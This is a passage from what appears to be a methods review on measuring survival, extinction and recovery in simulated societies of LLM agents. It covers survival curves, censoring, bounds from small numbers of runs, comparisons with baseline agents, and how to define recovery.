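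The study combines its four indicators (apples, trees, equality and how regularly agents eat) with a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low values. Three scores of 1 and one of 0.2 have an ordinary mean of 0.8 but a harmonic mean of 0.5. An equal distribution of apples therefore does less to offset the loss of trees in a group's combined score.

For two successive shocks, the 2024 method combines the scores x and y as

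((x + y)/2) · (1 + y − x),

which is meant to reward groups that improve. It can also reward a bad start. A group that scores 0.7 both times gets 0.70, but one that scores 0.5 and then 0.7 gets 0.72. Whenever the first score is above 0.5, a better response to the first shock lowers the total. In the original experiments, the trained agents scored higher after three mild shocks than after two. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues credit this to the reward for improvement, so it doesn't show that the extra shock left the group better off.

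### When a time average prefers extinction

Even the corrected score can rank a dead population above a recovering one. Suppose a shock hits at step 20 of a 100-step run. In the first population, performance averages 0.5 until step 40 and 0.9 afterwards. Its score is

(20 + 0.5 · 20 + 0.9 · 60)/100 = 0.84.

The second population performs perfectly until step 90, when its last member dies. Its score is 90/100 = 0.90.

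The ranking depends on when the experimenter stops the runs. If the first population had kept performing at 0.9 and the runs had lasted 107 steps or more, it would have scored higher than the second. After 200 steps, the first would score 0.87 and the second 0.45.

Any average over time has this weakness, including the population area and the reserve gap described earlier, so researchers should report the number of extinct runs alongside it.

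### Survival curves and unfinished runs

Extinctions need their own analysis, partly because many runs end before anything has died out. A survival curve shows the estimated share of populations still alive at each time. The usual method, called Kaplan–Meier, multiplies the chances of getting past each extinction:

S(t) = Π (1 − d/n).

The product covers every time up to t at which a population died out. At each of those times, d is the number of populations that died out and n is the number still under observation just before. *Censoring in Clinical Trials* explains that a censored case counts in n until its observation ends and never counts in d.

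Suppose an experimenter plans ten runs of 100 steps each. One population dies out at each of steps 30, 50 and 80, and a server failure ends two other runs at step 60. The Kaplan–Meier survival curve falls to 9/10 at step 30 and to 9/10 × 8/9 = 0.8 at step 50. Six populations are still under observation when the next one dies out at step 80, so the curve then falls to 0.8 × 5/6 ≈ 0.67. Counting the two interrupted runs as survivors would give a survival rate of 70%, leaving them out would give 62.5%, and counting them as extinct would give 50%.

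The method assumes that censored runs would have faced the same risk afterwards as the runs that continued. *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions* (Piovani, Nikolopoulos and Bonovas, 2021) shows how medical studies have gone wrong by ignoring this. The assumption probably holds for runs cut off by a server failure, but it may not hold for runs cut off by a spending limit. A world with more living agents needs more calls to the language model, so a fixed budget ends the healthiest runs first and makes survival look worse than it is.

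When measuring recovery, experimenters should count permanently extinct populations as unrecovered until the deadline rather than censor them. Piovani and colleagues describe a study of the drug remdesivir that mishandled patients who died and therefore overestimated how many improved. The same error is easy to make with simulated populations. Suppose that of ten shocked copies, five die out at step 10, four recover at step 20, and one is still damaged at the deadline. The recovery rate is 40%, but censoring the five extinct copies leaves only five at step 20 and raises the estimate to 80%.

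Average recovery times can mislead in a similar way. Suppose that after a mild shock, half the copies recover in 10 steps and half in 30, for a mean of 20. A harsher shock kills the slow half. The mean among the copies that recover falls to 10, although the shock did more damage.

Researchers have used survival analysis to study LLM agents, though not their extinction. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 84,540 trials in which agents could wait or take a reward early, as in the marshmallow test. Agents took the reward early in 14,025 trials. The remaining trials show only that the agent waited until the end.

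### What a handful of runs can rule out

If no population dies out in five runs, the true extinction rate could still be high. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside*, derive an upper limit for such cases. If the true rate is p, then n independent runs all survive with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the one-sided 95% bound:

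p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs without an extinction | Highest extinction rate compatible with them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

These bounds apply only to the run length that the experimenter tested. Showing that one condition is safer than another is also hard with few runs. If three of five populations die out in one condition and none of five in the other, a split this uneven would occur by chance about one time in six.

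More runs with the same prompt and model can't show whether the result holds for other prompts or models. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), small changes in how researchers described the agents affected group outcomes. Interaction between agents amplified the effect of one such change for three model families and reduced it for a fourth. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports 9,115 runs with 12 models. Only the finding that agents form shared conventions was robust, and no finding met the study's strictest standard for transfer. An experimenter who can do only 60 runs may therefore learn more from 20 runs with each of three wordings than from 60 with one.

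### Separating the agents from their world

A survival rate depends on both the agents and their world. To separate the two effects, an experimenter can put other decision-makers into the same world, such as random agents, which choose among the allowed actions by chance, and rule-based agents, which follow simple fixed instructions. A computed policy can show whether any course of action would have saved the population. To test whether recovery was possible, the policy has to start from the damaged state.

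| Random agents | Computed policy | LLM agents | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive | Survives | Survive | The world is too easy to test survival |
| Die out | Survives | Survive | The LLM agents' decisions helped |
| Die out | Survives | Die out | The LLM agents missed a way to survive |
| Survive | Survives | Die out | The LLM agents did worse than chance |
| Die out | Dies out | Die out | The world may be impossible to survive |

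Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, compared groups of GPT-5-mini agents with rule-based agents. In their game, 20 agents build industry and armies for up to 40 turns while drawing on a shared biosphere, and everyone loses if it runs out. The prompt falsely suggests that the agents can regenerate the biosphere. In each rule-based run, all agents had the same randomly chosen preferences for production and attack. For each GPT-5-mini group, they found the 1% of rule-based runs with resource levels and attack rates closest to that group's.

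These runs reproduced the broad trends but not the differences between prompts. The match suggests that the overall curves alone are weak evidence of sophisticated reasoning. It doesn't show that the language models followed similar rules, because choosing the best 1% makes a fairly good match likely.

In one part of the study, the starting biosphere seemed to determine the outcome. All runs that started with 2,000 units ended in extinction, and all that started with 10,000 ended with several survivors, whether or not the agents knew how much was left. Bhandary and colleagues attribute this to the limited starting resource.

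The rules of the game allow a further check. Each turn uses one unit of biosphere for every "black" (polluting) production block and for every military block beyond an agent's number of "green" ones. Each agent starts with five black, ten green and five military blocks, so 20 agents that did nothing would use 100 units per turn. They would exhaust 2,000 units by turn 20, but a world with 10,000 would still have 6,000 after 40 turns. Survival in the rich world is therefore no achievement. The language models kept 73% of the biosphere there when they couldn't see its level and 57% when they could, compared with 60% for agents that did nothing. (The abstract says that this information reduced depletion, but these figures show the opposite.)

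The extinctions in the poor world seem to have been avoidable, because agents can convert black blocks into green ones. If each agent converted one block per turn and no agent attacked or built up its army, converting them all would use at most 100 + 80 + 60 + 40 + 20 = 300 units, and consumption would then stop. So 2,000 units were enough for a peaceful group, unless the game has restrictions that the written rules don't mention. The agents failed to find or agree on this policy, and the false information about regeneration may have made it harder to find.

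### When the old state is the wrong target

All these measures need a definition of recovery, and Schweitzer argues that the obvious one, a return to the old state, can be the wrong goal. In his account, resilience combines robustness, the ability to withstand a shock, with adaptivity, the ability to change in response. More of both isn't always better, because managers of a very adaptable organisation may keep reorganising it until they destroy what made it robust. Voting rules in a simulated society could involve a similar trade-off. Requiring a large majority to change a catch limit protects a good limit during a brief panic, but makes it harder to change when the lake shrinks. In a shock test, the depth of the first drop mainly reflects robustness, and the speed and extent of the recovery mainly reflect adaptivity.

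High performance can also hide a loss of resilience. Schweitzer describes an open-source software project that came to depend on one central manager. Productivity rose while the network of developers became more fragile. When conflicts led to the manager's removal, the project went through a serious crisis. It later recovered with a more balanced network, but performed below its earlier peak. This is a single case, and Schweitzer only sketches the general relation between performance and resilience, without measured values. Still, it suggests that shocking a society when it is most productive may give a very different result than shocking it at an earlier checkpoint.

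Some systems have no steady state to return to. Schweitzer says a volatile organisation can be resilient if it returns to its usual cycle after a shock. If a population normally swings between 20 and 80 agents, a return to the average of 50 is little evidence of recovery, since the population passes through 50 in every cycle. A better test is whether the size and timing of its swings again match those of the undisturbed copies.

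In other cases, the society cannot return to its old state. Schweitzer distinguishes first-order solutions, which do more of the same, from second-order solutions, which change the system itself. In Rehm's fishery, covering the smallest lake's shortfall from the treasury is a first-order solution, which works only until the treasury is empty. Finding another source of food would be a second-order solution, if the rules allowed it. Schweitzer warns that second-order solutions are riskier and that nobody can know beforehand which will work better. In a simulation, however, an experimenter can try both on copies of the same damaged world.

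If the target is flexible, a researcher could describe almost any loss as a transformation. For example, exiling four of the five agents would bring the fishery's needs below what the lake can supply. The experimenter therefore has to define recovery before the first shock, specifying who must survive and what they must still be able to do.
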